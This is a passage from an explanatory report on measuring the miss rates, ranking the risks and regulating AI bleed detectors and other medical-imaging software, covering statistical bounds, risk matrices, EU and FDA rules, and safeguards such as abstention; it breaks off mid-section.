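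Innolitics' *Hyper Insight* summarises the evidence for one bleed detector, which its maker tested on 198 scans with a bleed and 196 without, from 13 American sites. The detector missed nine bleeds, a sensitivity of 95.45%. If 2% of the 198 bleeds were in the posterior fossa, the test had about four such cases, and a tool that detected all four could still miss half of such bleeds in use. Some recent tests are larger. Innolitics (2026) describes a tool for acute strokes caused by lost blood flow, tested on 2,027 scans from five hospital networks.

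The pass mark also allows far more misses than 1 in 1,000. According to a summary of its FDA file, the bleed detector Brainomix 360 Triage ICH had to show that the lower end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity was at least 80%. Its sensitivity was 89.2% on 341 scans, with an interval from 83.5% to 93.5%. These results are consistent with a true miss rate of 16%, which may be tolerable for triage but would be alarming in a tool that signs off scans on its own.

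Missed bleeds overall are too common to need the zero-failure bound. Alexopoulos and colleagues pooled 15 studies of FDA-approved detectors and found a sensitivity of 90.7%, so these tools missed about 9% of bleeds. The British audit, *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, found a miss rate of 14.3%. The bound matters for specific, dangerous failures that are hidden in an average, and for some of these, even pooled estimates are imprecise. The review's pooled sensitivity for epidural bleeds was 89.4%, with an interval from 68.0% to 97.1%, so the average miss rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 32%.

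Nearly all of this testing uses stored cases. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that 33 of 717 radiology devices, or 5%, had gone through prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases.

### Collecting or creating more cases

The simplest way to get more bleeds is to enrich the test set by deliberately including more diseased cases than a hospital would normally see. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* used 814 scans, of which 255 (31%) showed bleeds. One source supplied 204 bleeds in 395 scans and the other 51 in 419. At the invented network's prevalence of 5%, researchers would have had to collect 5,100 scans to find as many.

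Enrichment can bias the miss rate unless researchers choose the extra bleeds at random, which they rarely can. Large bleeds are easy to find in old reports, and so are the types that doctors describe in consistent words. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* finds a sensitivity of 85% for the Viz.ai detector across 4,203 consecutive head CT reports, which preserve the hospital's own mix of bleeds. The tool detected 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue, 79% of subarachnoid bleeds and 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled spaces. On a test set made up of equal numbers of the first two types, its sensitivity would be 86.5%. With four times as many of the first type as the second, it would be 91%.

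A team can correct for this by measuring performance on each type separately and weighting the results by how common each type is in its own hospital. The correction works only for features that somebody has labelled. If the enriched set contains few faint bleeds and nobody labelled them as faint, the estimate will remain too favourable.

Researchers can also make synthetic cases, for instance by inserting artificial bleeds into scans of healthy patients. They could produce 2,995 posterior fossa bleeds in a week and would know the correct answer for each. The result would apply to real patients only if the artificial bleeds were as hard to detect as real ones. A tool might detect all 2,995 only because inserting a bleed leaves a faint digital edge around it. Researchers could test for this by creating synthetic copies of several hundred real bleeds, matched for size, position and brightness,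 and checking whether the tool misses the same share of both. That comparison often has a margin of error of several percentage points, so it can't support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

Pooling scans from many hospitals provides more real cases but assumes that the hospitals are alike. If 30 hospitals each contribute ten posterior fossa bleeds and the tool misses none, the pooled upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. A hospital that relies only on its own ten cases has an upper limit of 26%. It should use the pooled figure only if its scanners and patients resemble those of the other 29. The hip fracture model lost a fifth of its sensitivity between Adelaide and Stanford, so hospitals should be cautious about assuming this resemblance.

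Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identify two errors in this kind of inference. The sample may not represent the population it came from, and the new case may not belong to that population. More data reduce only the first error. Pooled results from meta-analysis have the same limitation. Alexopoulos and colleagues interpret their pooled result as an average across studies, so the interval around 90.7% doesn't show how much a single hospital may differ from that average.

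### Adding prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each miss rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose the team thinks the posterior fossa miss rate is probably close to the tool's overall 5%. It could choose a prior with an average of 5% that counts for as much as 19 bleeds without a miss (statisticians would call it a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19). After ten more detections, the 95% upper limit is:

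1 − 0.05^(1/(19 + 10)) = 9.8%

Most of the improvement over 26% comes from the prior, which would give a limit of 14.6% even with no posterior fossa scans. The prior also assumes that posterior fossa bleeds are about as easy to detect as others, which is what the team wanted to find out. The same prior would have been badly misleading for the Viz.ai tool, which missed 15% of all bleeds but 56% of those in the fluid-filled spaces.

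A prior can also come from the manufacturer's record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n products, all of which met their reliability target. An observer who starts with no opinion about the method should give the next product this probability of meeting it:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For a company with eight successful tools, the formula gives a one in ten chance that the ninth falls short. It treats the tools as equally difficult to build, but success with a detector for spinal fractures may not make success with one for brain bleeds much more likely. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that software engineers have often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence.

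Experts can supply a prior when there are no comparable data. In structured expert judgement, a facilitator asks each expert separately for a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the facilitator knows, such as the share of last year's head scans that showed a bleed. Roger Cooke's method then gives more weight to experts whose ranges on these questions are accurate and reasonably narrow.

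Ten calibration questions can expose serious overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only five times out of ten, the expert is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly fewer than two times in a thousand. But the method assumes that someone who is accurate about common events is also accurate about rare ones. A radiologist gets regular feedback on how many scans show bleeding and almost none on how often a neural network overlooks a bleed beside the brainstem. Expert estimates are useful for choosing which failure to test next, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

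### Extrapolating from near-failures

Most detectors give each scan a score and flag the scan when the score passes a threshold. A bleed whose score barely passes is a near-failure. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record, can be used to estimate the failure rate from the pattern of near-failures.

Suppose the invented tool detects all of 2,000 large bleeds. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 670. The team then finds from the scores that 200 of the bleeds passed the threshold by less than three units, 20 by less than two, and 2 by less than one. The count falls tenfold with each unit closer to the threshold, so continuing the pattern would put 0.2 bleeds below it. The estimated miss rate is 0.2 in 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

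The general formula for such a tail is the generalised Pareto distribution. Among cases that have come within some chosen distance of failure, the probability of going a further distance x towards it is:

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how slowly the tail thins out. The tenfold steps in the example correspond to a ξ of zero, which makes the formula a simple exponential curve. Suppose four bleeds instead of two had passed by less than one unit. A curve with a ξ of 0.2 would fit those counts well, and the estimated miss rate would be about 1 in 1,600. This is a sixfold change in the estimate from two additional scans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

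A second weakness, which applies to software in particular, is that the method assumes failures are extreme versions of near-failures. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too great. A neural network's score changes gradually as a bleed gets fainter, so extrapolation may work reasonably well for faint bleeds. But it would not predict what happens when a scanner sends the wrong series of images, because those scans could score far below the threshold with no near-failures to give warning.

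Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each query in a set would lead a model to a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, and their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

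The invented network could apply the same idea to a model that drafts radiology reports. For each of 1,000 dictated findings, it would estimate the probability that the draft omits the bleed. If that probability is 1 in a million for 999 of the findings and 1 in 50 for the last, running each once will probably show no omissions, even though the last finding accounts for nearly all the risk. The forecast applies only to dictation like the sample. A new radiologist who dictates in a different order, or a template that puts old findings first, might cause omissions that trends in the earlier data would not have predicted.

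### The 1993 arguments against testing

Two 1993 papers on software for aircraft and similar systems reached discouraging conclusions about how small a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so the expected wait for the first failure in a test of one copy would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years.

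Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to extrapolate how the failure rate would fall as programmers removed bugs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

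Engineers had hoped to solve this problem with redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system goes by majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version failed once in a million inputs and the failures were independent, the system would fail on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli reply that nobody can assume independence, and that showing it requires directly measuring how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

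The invented network's figure of ten double misses a year also assumes that the two misses are independent. To show directly that both miss a bleed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scans, somebody would have to recheck about 30,000 scans and find no double misses.

Littlewood and Strigini considered how far other evidence could make up for limited testing. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, the observer must have nearly believed that before the test began. A good development record, a simple design and mathematical proof all add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that they don't add nearly enough.

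Safety standards have not resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, even though another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### How far the arguments apply to medicine

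Diagnostic tools have much easier reliability targets than aircraft controls. An unaided radiologist in the invented network misses 4% of bleeds, so no hospital would demand that software miss fewer than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also accept an easier target for surgical robots, because human surgery fails often enough that a moderately dependable robot might lower the risk.

Diagnostic software is also faster to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that their aircraft requirement, which takes over a million years to test at ten inputs a second, would take 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because real-time software rarely receives inputs that slowly, but diagnostic software often does. The invented network receives a scan about every five minutes, and a computer could work through 2,995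 stored scans in about two days at a minute each.

The limiting factor is the supply of bleeds with a confirmed diagnosis. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is correct can take longer than running the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the reference answers. A larger test set doesn't help with faint bleeds that the radiologists labeling the scans overlooked.

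According to the same article, testing has no fixed limit at a failure rate such as 1 in 10,000, although the 1993 paper is often said to set one. How low a failure rate a team can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. A few hundred or a few thousand bleeds are enough to estimate the average miss rate of a head CT tool, and the 1993 arguments are weak in that case.

A lower target failure rate takes more patients to verify. In a hypothetical hospital network, a missed bleed leads to death or permanent disability in 1 of every 100,000 scans. To show that the true rate is below that, the network would have to follow about 300,000 patients, which would take three years, and find no such outcome. A target of one in a million would take 30 years. Incident reports can add evidence once a tool is in use, and many hospitals together can collect it faster, but this would also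 expose more patients to the failure.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power, which did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however well it had done in tests. The equivalent for the head CT network would be to have a radiologist read every scan promptly, so that patients' safety doesn't depend on an unproven miss rate.

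### When the estimates expire

All these estimates describe a particular version of the software used on a particular mix of patients and scans. A difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and even a small one can overwhelm a carefully measured rate. Suppose the tool misses 1 in 1,000 bleeds in a test, and the network then buys a new scanner that takes 5% of the scans. If the tool misses half the bleeds on images from that scanner, the overall miss rate becomes:

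0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.6%

That is 1 bleed in 38. Whether the original test included 2,995 bleeds or 300,000, it would not have revealed the problem, because none of them came from the new scanner. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software's reliability can differ greatly between sites, and that engineers have no general way to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

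An update causes a similar problem, because retraining a model to catch more epidural bleeds may make it worse at finding other kinds. Littlewood and Strigini regard the possible damage from a bad fix as unbounded, and they think confidence can be regained only by running the changed software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The hospital can rerun its stored scans overnight, but this is a fair test only if the manufacturer hasn't used those scans to improve the model, especially the scans with bleeds the model missed.

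*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of test evidence carry a record of the exact system tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change would invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Retraining the model would mean measuring the miss rate again. Changing the alert's colour would not, though it might affect how quickly radiologists respond. Srivastava states that nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice. It also depends on someone knowing what has changed, and a hospital that uses a language model through an outside company may not know when the company replaces it.

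A new scanner is harder to deal with than a new model, because the hospital has no stored images from it. If it takes a tenth of the hypothetical network's scans, it will produce about ten posterior fossa bleeds a year. Even if the tool misses none of them, the network will need almost six years to bring the upper limit on the miss rate for that scanner back down to 5%.

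## Ranking the risks and deciding which are acceptable

Once each failure has a severity and an estimated probability, the team must decide which to fix first and which to tolerate. Most teams either multiply the scores into a single number or look up a rating in a grid. Both methods can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and neither determines how much risk is acceptable.

### Multiplying the scores

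In an FMEA, the team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, then multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN). A high detectability score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure. Shebl and colleagues give an example of two failures with the same RPN:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | RPN if severity rises by one |
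|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

In the invented head CT network, the first row could be a frequent delay that prolongs patients' headaches, and the second an occasional missed bleed that causes lasting injury. A team that ranks failures by RPN has no reason to deal with the missed bleed first. If both failures turn out to be slightly more severe than the team thought, the delay ranks above the missed bleed.

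Multiplying these scores, like averaging severity levels, wrongly treats ranks as measurements. Shebl and colleagues set out four objections to the RPN by Bowles, an engineering critic. One is that a one-point change in a score has uneven effects, as the table shows. Another is that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, with 24 combinations giving an RPN of 60.

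Bowles also objects to the gaps in the RPN scale, which runs from 1 to 1,000, because 88% of those numbers can never occur. The highest possible value below 1,000 is 900, so a team that lowers one score from 10 to 9 can report a 100-point improvement. Finally, he objects that comparing RPNs requires some measure of how much a point on one scale is worth on another. Multiplying the scores allows a failure that is easier to notice to offset a more severe injury, a trade that a hospital might not accept.

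Mercolli and colleagues used RPNs to analyse AI that looks for tumours on PET/CT scans. They scored a model's lack of robustness at 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, for an RPN of 240, the highest in their table. Seven other rows had a severity of 10, defined as catastrophic, but their RPNs were only 20 to 120. A physician's misreading of the data, for instance, scored 3 × 10 × 4 = 120.

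Ranking the model first is reasonable, but its RPN of 240 is partly due to the assumption that the clinic does not know how robust the model is, which is why detectability got the worst possible score. If better information or an extra check reduced that score to 5, the RPN would fall to 120 even though the model was no more robust. The rank also depends on where in the process the team records the failure. In the physician's step, "faulty AI output" is a cause of misinterpretation and scores 6 × 10 × 2 = 120, because a physician has a good chance of noticing the error. A team that recorded the problem only there would give it the same rank as ordinary human error.

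A simple improvement is to sort the list by severity and use the other scores only to order failures of equal severity. The missed bleed in the first table would then come before the headache. The team should keep all three scores next to each failure, because it can't tell from an RPN of 192 alone which kind of problem it has.

### Looking up the risk in a matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with severity bands along one side, probability bands along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. The team doesn't have to multiply anything, but the wide bands lose information. In an example from Khlaaf, the "occasional" band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If the invented network applied that band to the share of bleeds its tool misses, a tool that missed 10 of 5,000 bleeds would get the same probability rating as one that missed 450.

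Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the invented network measures severity in years of healthy life lost per patient, and its matrix has one band for failures that harm one to nine patients a year. Within that band, the matrix rates a loss of less than ten years per patient as "medium" and a loss of ten or more as "high".

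| Failure (invented) | Patients harmed a year | Years each patient loses | Total years lost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert lost at night | 1 | 10 | 10 | High |
| No flag for a rare type of bleed | 9 | 9 | 81 | Medium |

The lower-rated failure does eight times as much damage as the higher-rated one. Moving the boundary from ten years to eight would fix this pair but create the same problem for failures on either side of eight. A careful designer can prevent such reversals between the top and bottom ratings, but not between neighbouring ones.

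Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than guessing when common harms are mild and rare harms are severe. A grid with only four cells is enough. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the team rates a risk as high if both exceed 0.5, medium if one does and low if neither does:

| Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
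| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

In each row, probability and severity add up to 0.75. For any set of failures that fits this pattern, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so a team would do better choosing at random than following the ratings. Real failures won't fit the pattern exactly, but more severe diagnostic errors do tend to be rarer, with many short delays and few deaths.

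These results assume that the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone who thinks a death matters more than any number of headaches would sometimes prefer the matrix's order. But a matrix with wide bands doesn't apply that principle consistently either. A matrix is most useful for separating the worst risks from the trivial ones. A team that has numerical estimates should use them to rank everything in between.

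### Probability per what?

A probability means little until the team says what it is counting. In the invented network, a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist miss leads to death or permanent disability in 1 of every 100,000 scans. The same risk can look negligible or alarming in other units:

| Unit | Death or permanent disability after a double miss |
|---|---|
| One scan | 1 in 100,000 |
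| One patient with a bleed | 1 in 5,000 |
| One bleed that both readers miss | 1 in 10 |
| One year in the network | One patient expected; 63% chance of at least one |
| Ten years in the network | Ten patients expected; at least one is almost certain |

The choice can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Mercolli and colleagues give an occurrence score of 1 to failures with a frequency below 0.01% and 10 to those above 5%. This harm would score 1 if a team measured its frequency per scan, but 10 if a team estimated the chance of it happening in a given year. The two teams' RPNs would differ tenfold even though they agreed on all the facts.

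A criterion for acceptable risk therefore needs to specify the unit and the amount of use. "No more than 1 in 100,000 scans" permits one death or permanent disability a year in this network, but 20 a year if 20 networks of the same size buy the tool. Each network would still see about one a year, but the manufacturer would be responsible for a product involved in all 20. Whether one is acceptable also depends on how patients would do without the tool.

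Gasiola and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm without specifying whether the probability is for one interaction or a longer period. The chance that a single interaction with an AI system hurts somebody is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction hurts somebody during a year can be high, because it accumulates over people and time. A company could choose whichever probability gave the lower risk.

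Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". In another form they describe, a company could treat any harm missing from its data as having zero probability, which would reward it for collecting very little data. They attribute this view to frequentists, who define probability by how often an event occurs. But a careful frequentist would also report an upper limit. For example, after ten posterior fossa bleeds without a miss, the observed miss rate is zero and the upper limit is 26%. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder to hide a bad one.

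### When nobody can estimate the probability

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. The standard's companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, gives software failures, sabotage and poorly understood new hazards as typical cases. The manufacturer can accept the risk if the harm would be trivial, but if it could be serious, the manufacturer should assume a reasonable worst-case probability, which in some cases is 1.

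This reverses the incentive that worries Gasiola and colleagues. A company with no data can't claim a probability of zero, and it needs evidence to justify any figure below the worst case.

A manufacturer can assume that the software will fail without assuming that a patient will be harmed. Suppose the invented network sees 100 posterior fossa bleeds a year and doesn't know how many its tool misses. If it assumes that the tool misses all 100 and that the radiologist misses the usual 4%, four patients a year go home with an unreported bleed. At the network's general rate, 1 in 10 of them would die or be permanently disabled, which is about one patient every two and a half years. If the software signed off scans without a radiologist, the same assumption would lead to ten a year. The manufacturer can therefore use the rule to compare designs without knowing the tool's miss rate.

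Khlaaf considers estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns. That is a good reason to apply the worst-case rule to a hidden subgroup or an untested scanner. The rule would be excessive for the head CT tool's average miss rate, which the manufacturer can measure on a few hundred stored scans that show bleeds. A team that set every probability to 1 would rank its failures by severity alone.

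### Worst severity or expected harm

Some people think that severity should come first anyway. Others would rank failures by expected harm, which Gasiola and colleagues write as:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The sum covers every possible harmful event E, where P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. They object to relying on this sum alone because a disaster with a small enough probability can end up in the lowest category. In a severity-first approach, the analyst sets a severity threshold and estimates probabilities only for harms above it.

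The best argument for this order is that estimates of probability are usually less reliable than estimates of severity. A hypothetical tool that missed only 1 in 1,000 bleeds in testing, far fewer than the invented network's tool, could miss 1 in 38 after a hospital added one new scanner. An expected-harm ranking based on the test would then be wrong by a factor of about 26, but the severity estimate would still hold because a missed bleed could kill a patient at either rate. A company that wants a low risk rating will also find it easier to understate a probability than to deny that brain bleeds can be fatal.

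The best argument for ranking risks by expected harm is that a severity threshold can leave most of the injured patients out of the analysis. Each year, the radiologist in the invented network catches 240 bleeds that the tool missed, some of them late. Suppose 24 of those patients suffer a severe injury but recover within weeks. The NHS scale rates each of these injuries as "considerable" and the one death or permanent disability from a double miss as "major". A team with its threshold at "major" would never estimate how often the delays occur. If the same money could prevent either the 24 injuries or the one catastrophe, the hospital might still choose to prevent the catastrophe, but it should know that this leaves the 24 injuries unprevented.

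To calculate expected harm, the hospital must decide how many injuries are as bad as a death, and no scale in common use measures this. The hospital can avoid choosing an exact number by calculating the number at which its decision would change. Here, preventing the catastrophe does more good only if the catastrophe is worse than 24 temporary injuries.

The team can use both approaches if it applies them to different decisions. It could require a probability estimate and at least one safeguard for every failure that could credibly kill or permanently disable a patient, however rare the failure seems. It could then spend the rest of its budget where it would prevent the most expected harm, including less severe harm.

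Gasiola and colleagues also favour a combination. They would put severity first and then weigh the expected risk against the system's benefits and the cost of regulating it. They think the AI Act already implies this approach, because it bans certain practices however small the probability of harm. For example, it bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with limited exceptions. These bans are weaker evidence of how the Act treats medical devices, which usually come under it because they are already regulated products.

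### What the law requires in Europe

European device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefits and risks worse. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the AI Act also requires providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to identify and assess the risks, take measures against them and keep the residual risk at an acceptable level. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", and they found that the European Commission had not published a method for calculating risk.

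Device makers had disputed whether these duties would apply to them. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a political agreement reached on 7 May 2026 settled the question by keeping AI-enabled devices within the high-risk rules. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, had argued for applying AI requirements through device law alone. It complained that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical technology had not.

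The agreement became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. AI that forms part of a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The amendment narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI whose only purpose is something like convenience or efficient service. The provider decides the intended purpose, which leaves some room for risk hacking. A scanner manufacturer could say that a built-in function for sorting urgent images is meant only to save time. The invented head CT tool couldn't avoid high-risk status this way, because it is a medical device in its own right.

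The duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management was ready. Manufacturers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, so until the others appear, manufacturers will find it harder to know whether their risk management is good enough.

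The requirements could still change before 2028. Under the amendment, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties for products already covered by legislation that protects people equally well. If it does this for medical devices, manufacturers might get something close to the single route that MedTech Europe wanted.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

The FDA is still asking how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the grid it outlines for assessing risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information that doesn't direct action, giving information that does,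 acting under supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

Neither axis measures the probability of a wrong output. Independence partly substitutes for it, because an error is more likely to reach the patient if nobody has to approve the output. Suppose the invented network uses a language model to draft reports. The model would rank lower on the grid if a radiologist had to approve each draft than if the drafts went straight to the emergency doctor. That is sensible, particularly when nobody knows how often the model omits a bleed. But the model would stay in the same place on the grid even if its manufacturer cut those omissions by 90%, so the FDA would need to consider error rates separately.

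Those rates are difficult to measure. In a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA acknowledges that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. It suggests assessing competency instead, in a way loosely inspired by how doctors train and take exams. A device would go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation before it reaches patients.

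Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. It also notes that the FDA leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, so a developer could place its product on the grid without knowing whether the FDA would regulate it.

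The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). This might work for common errors that clinicians quickly notice, because monitoring would soon show how often they occur. It is much riskier for catastrophic failures. If one scan in 100,000 leads to a death or permanent disability, the invented network would see its first case after about a year, on average, and one case would be too few to estimate the rate reliably.

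The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Covington thinks a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later.

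## Safeguards built into the system

When a risk is too high to accept, the manufacturer must reduce it, following an order of preference set by ISO 14971 and also used in European device law. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains this order with examples from ordinary devices. The manufacturer should first try to make the device inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation can't occur, as with electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. If that isn't possible, it adds protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Warnings and training come last, for risks that protective measures don't reduce enough. Unlike a safe design, a warning depends on somebody remembering it.

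For the invented head CT tool, the options might look like this:

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Safer design | The reading list moves any unflagged scan to the top after one hour |
| Protective measure | The tool rejects images processed to show bone |
| Information | The label states that the test set had only ten posterior fossa bleeds |

Nobody knows how to design a neural network that never misses a bleed, so safer design mostly means limiting what can happen after a miss. The one-hour rule limits how long a scan waits for a radiologist, whether the flag is missing because the bleed is rare, the network received the wrong series of images, or the alert was lost. The rule doesn't help if the radiologist also misses the bleed, or if there are too few radiologists to keep up with the list.

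According to BSI, the manufacturer must verify that each measure is in place and works, and check that it creates no new risks. If the residual risk is unacceptable and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the device's benefits must outweigh it. Otherwise the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

### Lowering the alarm threshold

The cheapest protective measure is to flag scans at a lower score. Suppose the invented tool has a specificity of 90%, and that a lower threshold would raise its sensitivity from 95% to 98% but cut its specificity to 80%:

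| Per year (invented) | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds without a flag | 250 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Unflagged bleeds that the radiologist also misses (4%) | 10 | 4 |

The lower threshold produces about 63 more false alarms for each extra bleed the tool flags. That seems worthwhile if each false alarm only takes a minute to dismiss, but radiologists who see twice as many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. At this threshold, the tool correctly flags 4,900 bleeds a year, and there are six fewer double misses. If radiologists wrongly dismissed just one more correct flag in every 800 or so, that would cancel the gain. The hospital would have to measure this effect, because testing the software alone can't show it.

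A lower threshold mainly catches faint bleeds whose scores fall just short. It doesn't help when the network loses an alert, and it helps little when the model can't distinguish a type of bleed from healthy tissue. The head CT model that gave similar scores to scans with and without epidural bleeds had this second problem.

The final draft of ISO's new specification recommends setting the acceptance criteria for a machine-learning device at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If a team decides beforehand how many false alarms it will tolerate for each additional bleed detected, it can't later choose whichever threshold makes the results look best.

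### Abstention

Abstention means that the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. This adds little in a triage tool, because a message such as "uncertain, please read soon" has the same effect as a flag. It matters much more in software that signs off scans without a radiologist, because a person then looks at a doubtful scan only if the system abstains.

Suppose the invented tool worked this way and missed the same 250 bleeds. It gave 150 of them a probability between 10% and 50%, and the other 100 a probability below 1%. If it had to send every scan above 10% to a person, people would see the 150, but the software would sign off on the other 100. Lowering the threshold enough to include those would also send people a large share of the healthy scans.

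Abstention works only when the model gives low probabilities to its wrong answers, and on unfamiliar images it often doesn't. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that names surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations. When the model labelled something a grasper, the average probability it gave that label was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs, which involved different instruments. A rule to abstain below 85% would probably have rejected many of the familiar images and accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

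They found something similar with a model that separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They tested whether low confidence could identify unfamiliar scans, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.49 for scans of brain tumours. It was 0.19 for scans made with a different MRI setting, so the model was usually more confident about these scans than about familiar ones.

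The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Given an artificial X-ray with an apple-shaped patch, the model confidently labelled the patch a prosthesis. According to the report, the model substitutes the closest thing it has learned for something it was never trained to recognise. This is only one example, but it shows why an abstention rule can't be the only protection against strange inputs.

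On ordinary scans, confidence is probably a better guide, since a faint bleed tends to produce a middling score. The head CT team could check this by plotting the tool's score for every bleed it missed last year. If most scores are close to zero, abstention won't help much.

### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of check, called out-of-distribution detection, tests whether a scan resembles the ones the model was trained on, regardless of how sure the model is. The simplest version reads the label that the scanner attaches to the images and rejects anything that isn't an adult head CT in the right series. This fails when the label is wrong, for example, after somebody renames a scan protocol, so researchers also compare the images themselves with the training scans.

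A common method uses the numbers that a network computes inside itself while it processes a scan. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance:

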